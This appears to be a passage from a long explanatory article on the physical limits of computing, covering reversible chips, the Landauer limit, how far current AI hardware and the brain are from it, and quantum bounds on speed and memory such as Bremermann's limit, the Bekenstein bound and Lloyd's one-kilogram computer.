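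Vaire reports its results as a recovery factor, which the company's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines as the energy used to drive the logic divided by the energy lost per cycle. An ordinary circuit has a factor of 1, and the share of energy recovered is 1 minus the reciprocal of the factor. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports measured factors of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder at 500 megahertz, which correspond to recovering 44% and 29% of the energy. Simulations had predicted a factor of 2.

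Science News reports that the chip, tested in August 2025, used around 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. This figure is so close to 29% that it is probably the adder result restated, and it should not count as separate evidence. The higher factor comes from capacitors that do no computing.

The baseline matters more than the exact percentage. Quantum Zeitgeist says the test compared the resonator with a standard driver that switches the voltage abruptly. If both drove the same reversible adder, the test shows that the resonator recycles energy, but not that the chip beats a well-designed ordinary adder. A reversible adder with 1.41 times the switched capacitance of an ordinary one would lose the whole gain. Before the tests, Neal Anderson of the University of Massachusetts Amherst told Kahn (2025), in *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI says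 initial tests show*, that a significant step forward would mean beating a conventional chip with standard circuits and conventional clocking. Ice River met that standard by the Science News account, but may not have by the Quantum Zeitgeist account.

Vaire's second chip should help settle this, since Earley said its goal would be competitive performance, power and area. As of 21 September 2026, Vaire's news page listed no measurements from it. The company had earlier planned a commercially competitive chip for 2027 or 2028.

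A slower chip from the University of Edinburgh saved more energy. *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* (Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2025) describes the chip, a small neural network that sorts 64-pixel images of arrows by direction with over 95% accuracy. An equivalent conventional design used 2.1 to 6.8 times as much energy. However, the chip ran at only one megahertz, its power supply was on a separate circuit board, and the conventional design was simulated.

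### Resonators, leakage, errors and extra hardware

By DeBenedictis's count, about a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic chips. Many worked as expected, but none led to a chip large enough to sell. He thinks the main obstacle was energy loss in the inductor, the coil that stores energy between cycles. A reversible chip needs as much energy to flow through it as an ordinary one, and it saves energy only by recovering it. Engineers rate a resonator by its Q, which is 2π times the energy stored divided by the energy lost per cycle. With a Q of 100, the resonator loses about 6% of its stored energy per cycle, so the recovery factor cannot exceed 16 however good the logic is.

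DeBenedictis proposes superconducting "kinetic" inductors, which store energy in the motion of charge carriers and take up less room than coils. He calculates that a single layer of these could power a chip the size of Horse Ridge, a controller for quantum computers that already runs at 4 kelvin. An AI chip such as Nvidia's B200 would need hundreds of layers. Vaire plans to use a resonator with microscopic moving parts instead. Boing Boing (2025), summarising an article in *IEEE Spectrum*, gives its expected energy recovery as 99.97%, which would require a Q of at least 21,000.

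Leakage sets a different limit, because transistors pass a little current even when they are off. Thornton adds this loss to the charging formula, along with a fixed residue E₀ from imperfect switching:

energy per ramp ≈ CV² × (RC/t) + E₀ + P × t,

where P is the leakage power. Slower ramps reduce the first term and increase the last. Suppose the femtofarad wire leaks one nanoampere, so that P is 0.7 nanowatts, and ignore the residue. The best ramp then lasts 2.6 nanoseconds and wastes 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, 66 times less than abrupt charging but still about 1,300 times the Landauer limit. Better transistors would help, but cutting the leakage a hundredfold lowers the minimum only tenfold. Von Hippel mentions theoretical estimates that reversible chips could be up to 4,000 times more efficient than ordinary ones. In this example, that would take about 3,700 times less leakage and ramps 60 times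 slower. The residue can shrink too, and Sandia National Laboratories has developed a family of logic circuits that it calls "perfectly adiabatic".

Errors are a more basic objection, because they make erasure necessary again. If a fluctuation flips a bit, the backward run no longer returns the scratch memory to zeros, and the machine has to erase what remains. At an error rate of one in a billion steps, the entropy of the errors is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ bits per step, so the minimum heat per step is that fraction of the Landauer limit. A real machine would dissipate more, because it would be hard to locate the error. Even if it erased a thousand scratch bits after each error, at a full CV² each, the average would be only a millionth of CV² per step. That is far less than the 1% lost in a one-nanosecond ramp, so errors matter in principle but are not what limits present chips.

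The need for extra hardware is a stronger objection. Thornton notes that most adiabatic designs carry every signal on a pair of complementary wires, which roughly doubles the number of devices, and that they also need several carefully timed power supplies. According to Kahn, extra components and longer circuit paths reduced the energy savings of the prototypes that MIT built in the 1990s. Vaire replies that its approach needs only slightly more silicon, and that cooling ordinary chips now costs more than the extra silicon would. Earley and Frank also expect that cooler chips can be packed more closely, which would make up for some of the lost speed.

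Thornton doubts that anyone will use adiabatic circuits for a general-purpose processor. He expects them to suit repetitive work that keeps the hardware busy, such as the arithmetic inside an accelerator. Vaire, by contrast, predicts on its website that all computation will be reversible in 15 years.

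## How far chips and brains are from the energy limit

The gap between a current chip and the Landauer limit depends on how much energy the chip uses per operation and how many bits each operation erases.

NVIDIA says that a site with 40,000 of its Rubin processors and a 100-megawatt power supply can perform 2 × 10²¹ four-bit operations per second, or 2 × 10¹³ per joule. This figure is for "sparse" calculations and counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. For "dense" calculations, in which the chip does every multiplication, the figure is 1.4 × 10¹³ operations per joule, or about 71 femtojoules (71 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules) per operation. Both are peak rates, which real programs seldom reach.

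The number of erasures is harder to estimate. Joseph Carlsmith collects several estimates in Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). A four-bit operation takes in two four-bit numbers and returns one, so a machine that keeps neither input erases at least four bits. Intermediate steps erase more. Work by Hänninen and colleagues implies 128 erasures for a four-bit multiplication with the most efficient digital designs. Real chips erase about one bit every time a transistor switches, and even an eight-bit multiplier can contain 3,000 transistors.

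At ten erasures per operation, which is towards the low end, the Landauer limit at 300 kelvin allows

1 / (10 × 2.87 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule.

That is 2.5 million times what the Rubin site achieves on dense calculations. Assuming four erasures raises the headroom to 6.2 million, and assuming 128 lowers it to 190,000. A million-fold is a fair rough estimate, but it could easily be several times too high or too low.

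### Where a chip's energy goes

Modern chips use most of their energy on things other than arithmetic. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists typical energy figures for chips made with CMOS, the standard technology for silicon chips. The last column here converts the paper's figures into multiples of the Landauer limit.

| Event | Energy in femtojoules | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
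|---|---|---|
| Leakage through one transistor in 100 picoseconds | 0.001 | 350 |
| Switching one logic gate | 0.1 to 100 | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One 16-bit operation | 150 | 52 million |
| Sending one bit across the chip | 600 | 210 million |
| Sending one bit off the chip | 1,000 to 10,000 | 350 million to 3.5 billion |
| Reading one bit from DRAM | 5,000 | 1.7 billion |

Fetching a 16-bit number from DRAM takes 80,000 femtojoules, over 500 times as much energy as calculating with it. Chip designers therefore try to reuse each number many times before fetching another. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, a study of brain-inspired networks, cites a review by Dally and colleagues that gives a larger ratio. In that review, adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules and fetching them from memory takes 1.3 million.

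Even when a chip reuses its data well, arithmetic uses a minor part of the energy. Ho and colleagues use the H100, an earlier NVIDIA processor, as their reference. It performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second on 700 watts, or about 700 femtojoules per operation. If the arithmetic takes 150 femtojoules, nearly four fifths of the energy goes elsewhere.

Wires use so much energy because a chip has to charge them. An on-chip wire has a capacitance of about 2 picofarads (2 × 10⁻¹² farads) per centimetre, whatever the size of the transistors at its ends. Ho and colleagues found that industry reports gave almost the same value from 2007 to 2022. Over that period, transistors shrank and needed less energy to switch, while the total length of wire on a chip grew to kilometres.

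The small leakage from each transistor adds up across a processor. At ten nanoamperes each, the H100's 80 billion transistors would leak 520 watts, most of the power the processor draws. In newer transistors called FinFETs, the leakage can be about 50,000 times smaller, which would cut the total to about a hundredth of a watt. Ho and colleagues therefore leave leakage out of their estimate of the best that such chips could do.

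### The ceiling for conventional silicon

That estimate adds the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires:

energy per operation = N × (Q + C × L × V²).

N is the number of transistors that switch during an operation, with one wire for each. Q is the energy per switch, C the capacitance of a wire per unit length, L the wire's length and V the supply voltage. The operation is again a four-bit one. For each quantity, the team chose a range of values that might be achievable at the limit:

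| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (Q) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | Earlier estimates for reliable, irreversible switches |
| Switches per operation (N) | 30 to 3,000 | A bare multiplier has about 300 transistors, perhaps a tenth of them active, but control circuits can add ten times as many |
| Wire capacitance (C) | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per centimetre | Today's value, or a tenfold improvement |
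| Wire length (L) | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | Five times the spacing of future transistors |
| Voltage (V) | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | An industry forecast at the top, and a value just below the best test circuits at the bottom |

At the logarithmic midpoints of these ranges, the switches use about 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation and the wires 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, which would allow 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew values at random from the ranges many times and got an average of 4.7 × 10¹⁵. The average is lower because a high value for either the switches or the wires is enough to make the total energy high. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of five), so a reasonable range is about 10¹⁵ to 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations per joule.

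The paper gives kT ln 2 at 300 kelvin as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is roughly kT. The correct value is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The error hardly affects the result, because the range for Q comes from other published estimates, which already allow for the extra energy that conventional circuits use for reliability.

With a ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, the Rubin site has a headroom of about 340 on dense calculations, or 235 by the sparse figure. One standard deviation either way gives 70 to 1,700 for dense calculations. Surprisingly, this is more headroom than the 207 Ho and colleagues found for the older H100. The number format partly explains the difference. Ho and colleagues compared 16-bit operations and assumed that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, so that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a four-bit one. On 16-bit work, the Rubin site performs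 1.6 × 10¹² operations per joule and has a headroom of about 180. Its 16-bit operations take only about nine times as much energy as its four-bit ones, so switching to the shorter format saves less energy than the assumption implies.

The two figures also include different energy uses. The H100's 700 watts are for the processor alone, while 100 megawatts for a whole site comes to 2,500 watts per processor, including everything around it, so the Rubin chip on its own must be closer to the ceiling than the site is. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* requires any per-joule figure to be reported with the energy flows it includes, because of differences like this.

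Such a ceiling can be too high or too low. It looks optimistic about wires, because Ho and colleagues count only those inside the arithmetic unit and leave out traffic to memory, which has the largest entries in their own table. The industry roadmap they cite projects that by 2037 wire capacitance will be unchanged, transistor spacing will fall from 48 to 38 nanometres, and supply voltage will fall from about 0.7 to 0.6 volts. Together these changes would cut the energy per wire by a factor of only 1.7. If efficiency instead kept doubling every 2.7 years, as it had for graphics processors up to 2023, a 340-fold improvement would take about 23 years.

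A machine could still exceed the ceiling without breaking any physical law, because the estimate covers only digital chips that represent bits by charge, keep memory separate from logic and lose the energy of every switch. It excludes light-based links, analogue circuits, memory that computes in place, carbon nanotubes, and the reversible chips that Vaire and others are trying to build.

| | Four-bit operations per joule | Headroom of the Rubin site (dense) |
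|---|---|---|
| Rubin site | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| Conventional silicon, estimated by Ho and colleagues | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 340 |
| Landauer limit, 128 erasures per operation | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ | 190,000 |
| Landauer limit, 10 erasures per operation | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 2.5 million |

Ordinary chips might close a factor of 340 in the 2.5-million-fold gap. Closing the remaining factor of 7,400 would require a different sort of machine.

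### What a brain does with 20 watts

At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the Landauer limit means that 20 watts, the brain's power consumption, can erase at most 6.7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Comparing the brain with chips also requires an estimate of how much computing the brain does, which is far more uncertain than the same estimate for chips.

Neurons communicate by electrical pulses called spikes, which affect other neurons at junctions called synapses. Carlsmith's preferred method estimates how many spikes reach synapses each second and how many FLOPs a computer would need to reproduce the effect of each, then allows for the neurons' own processing and for learning. He finds it plausible that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would be enough to match what the brain can do, given the right software. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would suffice, and gives less than a 10% chance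 that matching the brain would require more than 10²¹.

If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it achieves 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, between three and four times the Rubin site's dense four-bit figure. At the bottom of Carlsmith's range, the site is 28 times more efficient than the brain, and at the top it is 360 times less efficient. NIST's *Brain-Inspired Computing Can Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices*, a blog post from the US standards agency, gives a figure of 10¹⁸ operations per second, which would make the brain about 3,600 times more efficient than the site. Claims that the brain easily beats silicon on energy usually depend on a figure this high. Carlsmith's figures describe what a computer would need to match the brain, and the brain itself may not do anything resembling a FLOP.

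Measurements of nerve cells avoid this problem. *Brain activity and cognition* cites a study of blowfly vision by Laughlin and colleagues, in which one bit of information took about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, some 17 million times the Landauer limit. According to Carlsmith, a typical spike in the cortex dissipates 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ kT. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert says that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon, the fibre that carries spikes to other cells. He expects this to be very far from the theoretical limit, although some processes inside cells are very efficient. The physicist Jess Riedel gives a similar opinion in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), and suggests that nerves need so much energy partly because their many moving parts require redundancy.

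*Neural Computation at the Thermal Limit* (Levy, Berger and Fleidervish, 2014) calculates the energy a single neuron uses per bit. The neuron's membrane stores charge like a capacitor of about 300 picofarads. To fire, the neuron's voltage must rise from −66 to −50 millivolts, which involves about 2.7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. If each spike carries six bits, that is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit, close to the blowfly figure. Inhibitory signals and leakage through the membrane raise this another hundredfold.

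Levy and colleagues also argue that 99.998% of this energy goes to communication within the neuron rather than computation. About 5,000 incoming signals add up to the 16 millivolts needed for a spike, so each contributes around 3 microvolts at the place where the spike starts. Random thermal motion makes the voltage there fluctuate by 3.8 microvolts. The signals are therefore about as small as they can be without disappearing in the noise, and they propose that the last step before a spike uses close to kT ln 2 per bit. This is a hypothesis from a simplified model, and it concerns one small part of what a neuron does.

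Communication's share of the energy depends on what counts as computation. In a 2021 energy audit of the human cortex, Levy and Victoria Calvert defined computation differently and found that communication used 35 times as much energy as computation, far less than the 50,000 times implied by a share of 99.998%. By either definition, brains, like chips, spend most of their energy moving information.

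### Is the brain near its limit?

Wolpert and Riedel both think the brain is far from the physical limit, while Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that it is probably within a factor of ten or so for a computer of its size. He was partly answering Yudkowsky, who had put the gap at a factor of about a million. The size of the gap matters in arguments about AI because hardware that matched the brain's energy efficiency could keep improving for a long time if Yudkowsky is right, but would have little room left if Cannell is.

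According to Cannell, a switch that works at the Landauer limit with a tiny energy barrier flips at random almost half the time. He estimates that limiting errors to one in a hundred takes 0.1 electronvolts (1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules), and that highly reliable switching takes about one electronvolt, some 55 times the Landauer limit.

He then applies the same minimum to wires. He models a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, roughly the wavelength of an electron, and assumes that each bit uses one unit of switching energy per tile. A reliable signal then takes about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, and an unreliable one with error correction takes about 10. At an average of ten bits per second, all the wiring in the brain would use between 0.1 and 1 watt.

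Cannell estimates that the brain's synapses need a minimum of another 0.1 to 1 watt. He treats a synapse as an analogue device that multiplies two numbers with up to eight bits of precision. An analogue signal that precise needs about 100,000 charge carriers, because with fewer, random variation in their number would hide the smaller differences. The two minimums add up to 0.2 to 2 watts, and he takes the brain's actual consumption to be about 10 watts.

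The main reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, disputes each step. The energy that makes a bit reliable does not all have to become heat, as Barros and colleagues showed with a cantilever. Physics also does not require multiplication to be analogue. Cannell's synapse needs about 6,000 electronvolts, whereas the Landauer limit for multiplying two eight-bit numbers digitally is below 0.32 electronvolts. As for wires, thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever stops it can recover the energy that set it moving.

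Cannell answered that he meant conventional, irreversible computers, in which all the signal energy turns into heat, and agreed that he should say so more often. He considers superconducting wires impractical for the foreseeable future and light-based links too bulky for the short connections that make up most of a chip. He also objected that the figure of 0.32 electronvolts leaves out reliability and the wiring inside a multiplier.

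He has a good case for conventional machines. By the square rule, the ceiling that Ho and colleagues calculated for silicon corresponds to about 5,300 electronvolts per eight-bit operation. This is very close to his figure of 6,000 for a synapse, though they used a different method. His figure for wires also agrees with theirs, because charging a millimetre of on-chip wire to one volt stores about 100 femtojoules.

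Despite this agreement, Cannell's wire rule is not a law of physics, because the energy depends on the wire's shape, its voltage and how the circuit drives it, all of which engineers can change. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* tested the rule against 10-gigabit Ethernet, which sends data through 100 metres of copper cable using 2 to 5 watts at each end. With data flowing both ways, this is 2 to 5 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, including the electronics at the ends. That is less than Cannell's figure for unreliable signals and at most a twentieth of his figure for reliable ones.

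Cannell's factor of ten and Yudkowsky's six orders of magnitude can therefore both be right, because they measure distance from different limits. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations per second, and with the same ten erasures per operation as for the Rubin site, a computer doing the brain's work would erase 10¹⁶ bits per second. The Landauer limit would allow about 700,000 times as many erasures on 20 watts. The factor of ten applies to systems that signal with charge and lose all the signal energy, and is little guide to machines that work in other ways. Biology is more limited still, because it has to build with cells. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* reports that human axons, which a machine doesn't need, may already be about as small as physics allows.

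### Energy and speed

A system's efficiency in operations per joule does not determine how fast it thinks. Cannell estimates that chips are roughly a million times faster than neurons, and attributes the brain's slowness to its energy budget. Digital circuits at the brain's very low voltages could still run at megahertz rates. But power is energy per operation times operations per second, so a machine with the brain's design and efficiency would need 10 kilowatts to run a thousand times faster and 10 megawatts to run a million times faster.

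An animal that has to find its own food cannot use 10 kilowatts for thinking, but a data centre can. Another commenter compared birds with aircraft: birds fly a long way per calorie, but aircraft burn cheap fuel and get from New York to London much sooner. In reply, Cannell estimated that about 1,000 graphics processors could run 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network on one megawatt, if anybody knew how to train it. Each copy would use a kilowatt, around 100 times his figure for the brain. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost less than $900 a year, so a machine could be a hundred times less efficient than a brain and still cost much less to run than a human salary.

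The copies would think at about human speed, however. One processor can do enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized network but, by Cannell's estimate, has less than a thousandth of the memory needed. The network therefore has to be spread over all 1,000 processors, which together can do enough arithmetic to run 1,000 copies at once. Adding more processors of the same kind would allow more copies, but not faster ones. Moving the data again takes most of the energy. Reading a brain-sized network's 10¹⁵ bits across three centimetres takes about 3,000 joules, so doing it 100 times a second for a single copy would take 300 kilowatts. Running many copies together reduces the energy per copy, because they all use each number read from memory. A brain avoids most of this energy use by storing the strength of each connection in the synapse that uses it. It sends only the neurons' outputs over long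 distances, which Cannell estimates is about 10,000 times less data.

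## The greatest speed and memory a given mass allows

A machine that erased nothing could in principle compute without giving off heat, but it would still have to contain energy. Quantum mechanics limits how fast a system can change, and the limit rises with the system's energy. Another relation, between energy, size and entropy, limits how much information the machine can store. Together, these relations give the maximum speed and memory of a computer made from a kilogram of matter.

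### The shortest time for a bit flip

The state of a quantum system is a combination of energy levels. Each level has a phase that turns like the hand of a clock, E/h times per second, where E is the level's energy and h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Only differences between phases have observable effects, so a system in a single level never changes.

A proton is a simple example, because it acts as a tiny magnet whose direction can represent a quantum bit, or qubit. In a magnetic field of 10 tesla, it has two energy levels about 2.8 × 10⁻²⁵ joules apart, one with the magnet along the field and one with it against the field. A proton that points sideways is an equal combination of the two. Their phases change at different rates, so the proton's direction rotates around the field, and after half a turn it points the opposite way. A measurement can always tell these two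 directions apart, so physicists call them fully distinguishable, or orthogonal. The half-turn takes h divided by twice the energy gap, or 1.2 nanoseconds.

If the lower level counts as zero, the proton's average energy E is half the gap. The spread of its energy, ΔE (the standard deviation), is also half the gap. The flip therefore takes exactly h/4E, which here equals h/4ΔE. No isolated system with the same average energy or the same spread can do better, because the time t that it needs to reach a fully distinguishable state obeys two quantum speed limits:

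t ≥ h/4ΔE (Mandelstam and Tamm, 1945)

t ≥ h/4E (Margolus and Levitin, 1998)

The proof of the later limit, by Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, is short. For a level of energy Eₙ, let x = 2πEₙt/h, the angle through which its phase has turned. The starting state and the state at time t are fully distinguishable only if the average of cos x and the average of sin x, taken over all the levels in the combination, are both zero. For any x from zero upwards,

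cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x).

Averaging both sides over the levels gives 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t cannot be less than h/4E.

Both limits are needed. A system in a single high energy level never changes despite having plenty of energy, and only the Mandelstam–Tamm limit reflects this. If a system has one chance in 10,000 of being in a very high level and is otherwise in its lowest, its energy spread is about 100 times its average energy, so the Mandelstam–Tamm limit alone would allow a flip 100 times sooner than the Margolus–Levitin limit does. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, showed that a system can reach both limits at once when E and ΔE are equal, as they are for the proton.

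A system changes state fastest when it switches back and forth between two states. Margolus and Levitin found that a long sequence of different states takes at least h/2E per step, so an extra joule can add at most 3 × 10³³ steps per second. At one electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), roughly the energy scale of chemistry, a single switch between two states takes at least one femtosecond.

These limits concern the energy a system contains, not how much of it turns into heat. *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* (Bormashenko, 2024) puts the minimum heat from erasing a bit, kT ln 2, into the Margolus–Levitin formula to get a minimum erasure time, and concludes that cooling a computer slows it down. At 300 kelvin the formula gives 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, not the 10⁻¹¹ seconds printed in the paper. This isn't a true minimum either, because a device can use far more than kT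 ln 2 to flip a bit and recover most of that energy afterwards, as the resonator in an adiabatic chip does.

### Bremermann's limit and its derivation

Hans Bremermann had proposed a limit of this kind in 1962, while studying whether faster computers could solve hard problems by trying every possibility. He counted a machine's whole mass m as energy, mc², and divided by h. For one kilogram this gives 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second. As *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics* (2009) recounts, he noted that even a computer with the mass of the Earth, which could process 10⁷⁵ bits per second, would be far too slow for some searches. One estimate puts the number of possible move sequences in chess at 10¹²⁰. Going through them all would take this computer 10⁴⁵ seconds, or more than 10³⁷ years.

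Bremermann's conclusion about chess holds up better than his derivation. He used the uncertainty relation ΔE Δt ≥ h and took Δt to be the time needed to measure an energy with accuracy ΔE. Lloyd calls this reading a fallacy that Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm had refuted, since Δt is the time the system needs to change. In their review *Quantum speed limits*, Deffner and Campbell (2017) describe another weak step. Bremermann equated the noise energy in Shannon's formula for a communication channel with ΔE, and the physicist Jacob Bekenstein soon objected that the two need not be related.

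The Margolus–Levitin limit is only four times higher. The two limits are close partly because dividing an energy by Planck's constant gives a rate, so any limit on speed that depends only on E and h must be a multiple of E/h.

*Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics* adds a correction for serial machines, which take one step at a time. A one-kilogram processor making mc²/h steps per second, with a signal crossing it at each step, would have to be smaller than 2.2 × 10⁻⁴² metres, but it would become a black hole long before it got that small. The paper concludes that gravity limits any serial processor, whatever its mass, to about 10⁴³ bits per second. A machine that does many things at once can exceed this rate in total.

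### The Bekenstein bound

The Bekenstein bound is the most entropy S that a system can have if its total energy is E, including the energy of its mass, and it fits inside a sphere of radius R:

S ≤ 2πkRE/ħc.

Here ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. Dividing the bound by k ln 2 converts it to bits. For one kilogram, the bound is 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits per metre of radius, so a one-litre sphere of that mass, with a radius of 6.2 centimetres, could hold at most 1.6 × 10⁴² bits.

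Bekenstein arrived at this in 1981 by imagining an object that falls into a black hole. The object's entropy vanishes from the outside world. For the second law of thermodynamics to hold, the black hole must have its own entropy, which is proportional to its surface area. Lowering the object in as gently as possible adds at least 8πGRE/c⁴ to that area, where G is the gravitational constant, and this raises the hole's entropy by 2πkRE/ħc. If the object had contained more entropy than that, the total would have fallen.

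A black hole reaches the bound exactly. Its radius is 2Gm/c² and its energy is mc², so the formula gives an entropy of 4πkGm²/ħc, which matches the value implied by its surface area. Other objects of the same mass can store more, because a black hole packs its mass into the smallest possible radius and the bound shrinks with the radius. One kilogram of black hole holds 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, about five million gigabytes, and a kilogram of ordinary atoms could hold far more. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect alien technology, wrongly describes the bound as if no object of mass m could store more than a black hole of mass m. Black holes have the greatest entropy for their size, at about 10⁶⁹ bits per square metre of surface. Filling a one-litre sphere to that level would take seven times the mass of the Earth.

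*The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) notes that some natural definitions of S and E lead to violations of the bound, and that a different choice by Horacio Casini allowed a rigorous proof of one form of it. A well-known difficulty was that nature might contain many more species of particle than anyone has found. A box holding a single particle would then have more possible states, and so more entropy, with no more energy. Casini compared the contents of a region with empty space, which fluctuates in quantum theory. A weak signal in a small region is hard to distinguish from those fluctuations, so additional species add fewer usable states than a simple count suggests.

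Casini's proof makes no use of black holes. It uses the fact that relative entropy is never negative, which Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet also used to derive the Landauer limit. According to *Relative Entropy and Holography* (2013), the bound rests only on quantum mechanics and special relativity. This makes it much more secure than its origin suggests, because it does not depend on a theory of quantum gravity, and no such theory has been tested.

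Even so, a limit on entropy is not automatically a limit on every use of information. Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, call the usual interpretation "folklore rather than established fact" and test it on a communication problem. A stationary sender, Alice, signals by creating one particle from a choice of several species. The receiver, Bob, accelerates constantly. He can observe only part of space and, because of an effect of quantum theory, experiences empty space as warm, which adds noise to the signal. Hayden and Wang calculated how much information gets through:

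- Ordinary bits and qubits obey the bound set by the energy and the region that Bob can observe.
- If Alice and Bob share entangled particles beforehand, the number of bits can grow without limit as the number of species increases. Hayden and Wang expected this, because the bound does not count whatever carries the shared particles.
- Zero-bits break the bound even without such help. A zero-bit lets Bob test whether a message matches one particular state, but not read the message in full.

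If Alice's region and energy are also limited, all of these capacities, including the one for zero-bits, obey a version of the bound. A computer's memory stores ordinary bits, which the computer writes and reads inside its own volume, so these exceptions are unlikely to help it.

The bound also implies a limit on speed. Dividing the most bits that a sphere can hold by the time light takes to cross it gives πE/(ħ ln 2), or 3.9 × 10⁵¹ bits per second for one kilogram, whatever its size. This is the greatest rate at which an outsider could read the contents. The limit is 28 times Bremermann's figure but has the same form, and physicists now often name the two men together. *Quantum speed limits and the maximal rate of information production* (2019) obtains bounds of the same type from the quantum speed limit and a theorem on how much entropy can change when a state changes slightly.

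### Lloyd's one-kilogram, one-litre computer

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, published in 2000, Lloyd works out what a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre could do at most. Its energy is mc², or 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules. With one operation per flip, the Margolus–Levitin limit allows

4E/h = 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

The rate for long sequences of different states would be half this. Dividing the energy among more logic gates makes each gate slower and leaves the total rate unchanged.

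NVIDIA's 100-megawatt Rubin site performs about 1.4 × 10²¹ dense four-bit operations per second. Even if each of those counts as ten elementary operations, the site is 28 orders of magnitude slower than a single kilogram computing at the limit. According to Lloyd, real computers fall so far short because nearly all their energy stays in the mass of their atoms, where it does no computing, and because they use huge numbers of electrons to represent each bit.

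For the memory, Lloyd does not use the Bekenstein bound. He asks instead how much entropy the energy would have if all the mass turned into light filling the litre. Light with that much energy in that volume has a temperature T of 5.87 × 10⁸ kelvin, and its entropy is

4E/3T = 2.04 × 10⁸ joules per kelvin.

Dividing the entropy by k ln 2 gives 2.1 × 10³¹ bits. The Bekenstein bound is 75 billion times higher, but Lloyd's figure is for a known kind of matter. Even if unknown particles multiplied the number of species by 10,000, the memory would be only ten times larger.

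With all its memory in use, the machine could flip each bit 2.5 × 10¹⁹ times a second. Every bit could flip eight billion times in the third of a nanosecond that light takes to cross ten centimetres. The computer would therefore have to work on a huge number of almost separate problems.

Lloyd compares the contents to a thermonuclear explosion. He also assumes complete control over every particle, which nobody knows how to achieve at such energies. Even with nearly perfect control, errors would be a serious problem, because the machine has to erase them and get rid of the heat. A litre cube has a surface of 0.06 square metres, and at 5.87 × 10⁸ kelvin it radiates 4.0 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun. At that temperature the Landauer limit is 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, so the radiation can carry away 7.2 × 10⁴⁰ erased bits per second. The machine can therefore afford at most

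(7.2 × 10⁴⁰) / (5.4 × 10⁵⁰) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ errors per operation.

An error rate above 10⁻¹⁰ would make the machine overheat. Even at that rate, removing the errors would mean taking in and giving off the machine's entire mass-energy every fifth of a nanosecond. Lloyd concludes that such a computer would have to run well below its maximum speed. A lower error rate would reduce the power needed, but 10⁻¹⁰ is already hard to achieve.

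### Ordinary matter and black holes

A more realistic machine would leave its atoms intact. A kilogram of ordinary matter has about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, and small quantum computers already store one bit on a single nucleus or atom. Electric and magnetic forces between nuclei and electrons could flip each bit about 10¹⁵ times a second, so the kilogram could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. By the Margolus–Levitin limit, that rate requires 1.7 million joules, less than half the energy released by a kilogram of TNT.

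Heat would limit such a computer much more than its energy content would. Running on 100 watts at 300 kelvin, it could erase 3.5 × 10²² bits per second, so only one operation in 3 × 10¹⁷ could erase a bit, including any erasures needed to correct errors. If every operation erased a bit, the machine would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, well over a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Getting data in and out is also difficult. At 10¹² bits per second, reading the memory's 10²⁵ bits takes over 300,000 years. Faster channels need more power. According to *The Search for Technosignatures*, a signal of a billion bits per second requires at least about 10⁻¹⁶ watts, and the minimum for a single channel rises with the square of the rate. Reading the whole memory in one second would take about 10¹⁶ watts through one channel, or 10¹⁰ watts through a million. Lloyd therefore expects such a machine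 to need many parallel channels.

At the other extreme, the kilogram compressed into a black hole would have a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres. Its total speed would be the same as that of the litre of light, because its energy is the same, but it would have far fewer bits and could flip each one far more often. A signal could travel around the hole in about the time a bit takes to flip, so this computer could work on a single problem one step after another.

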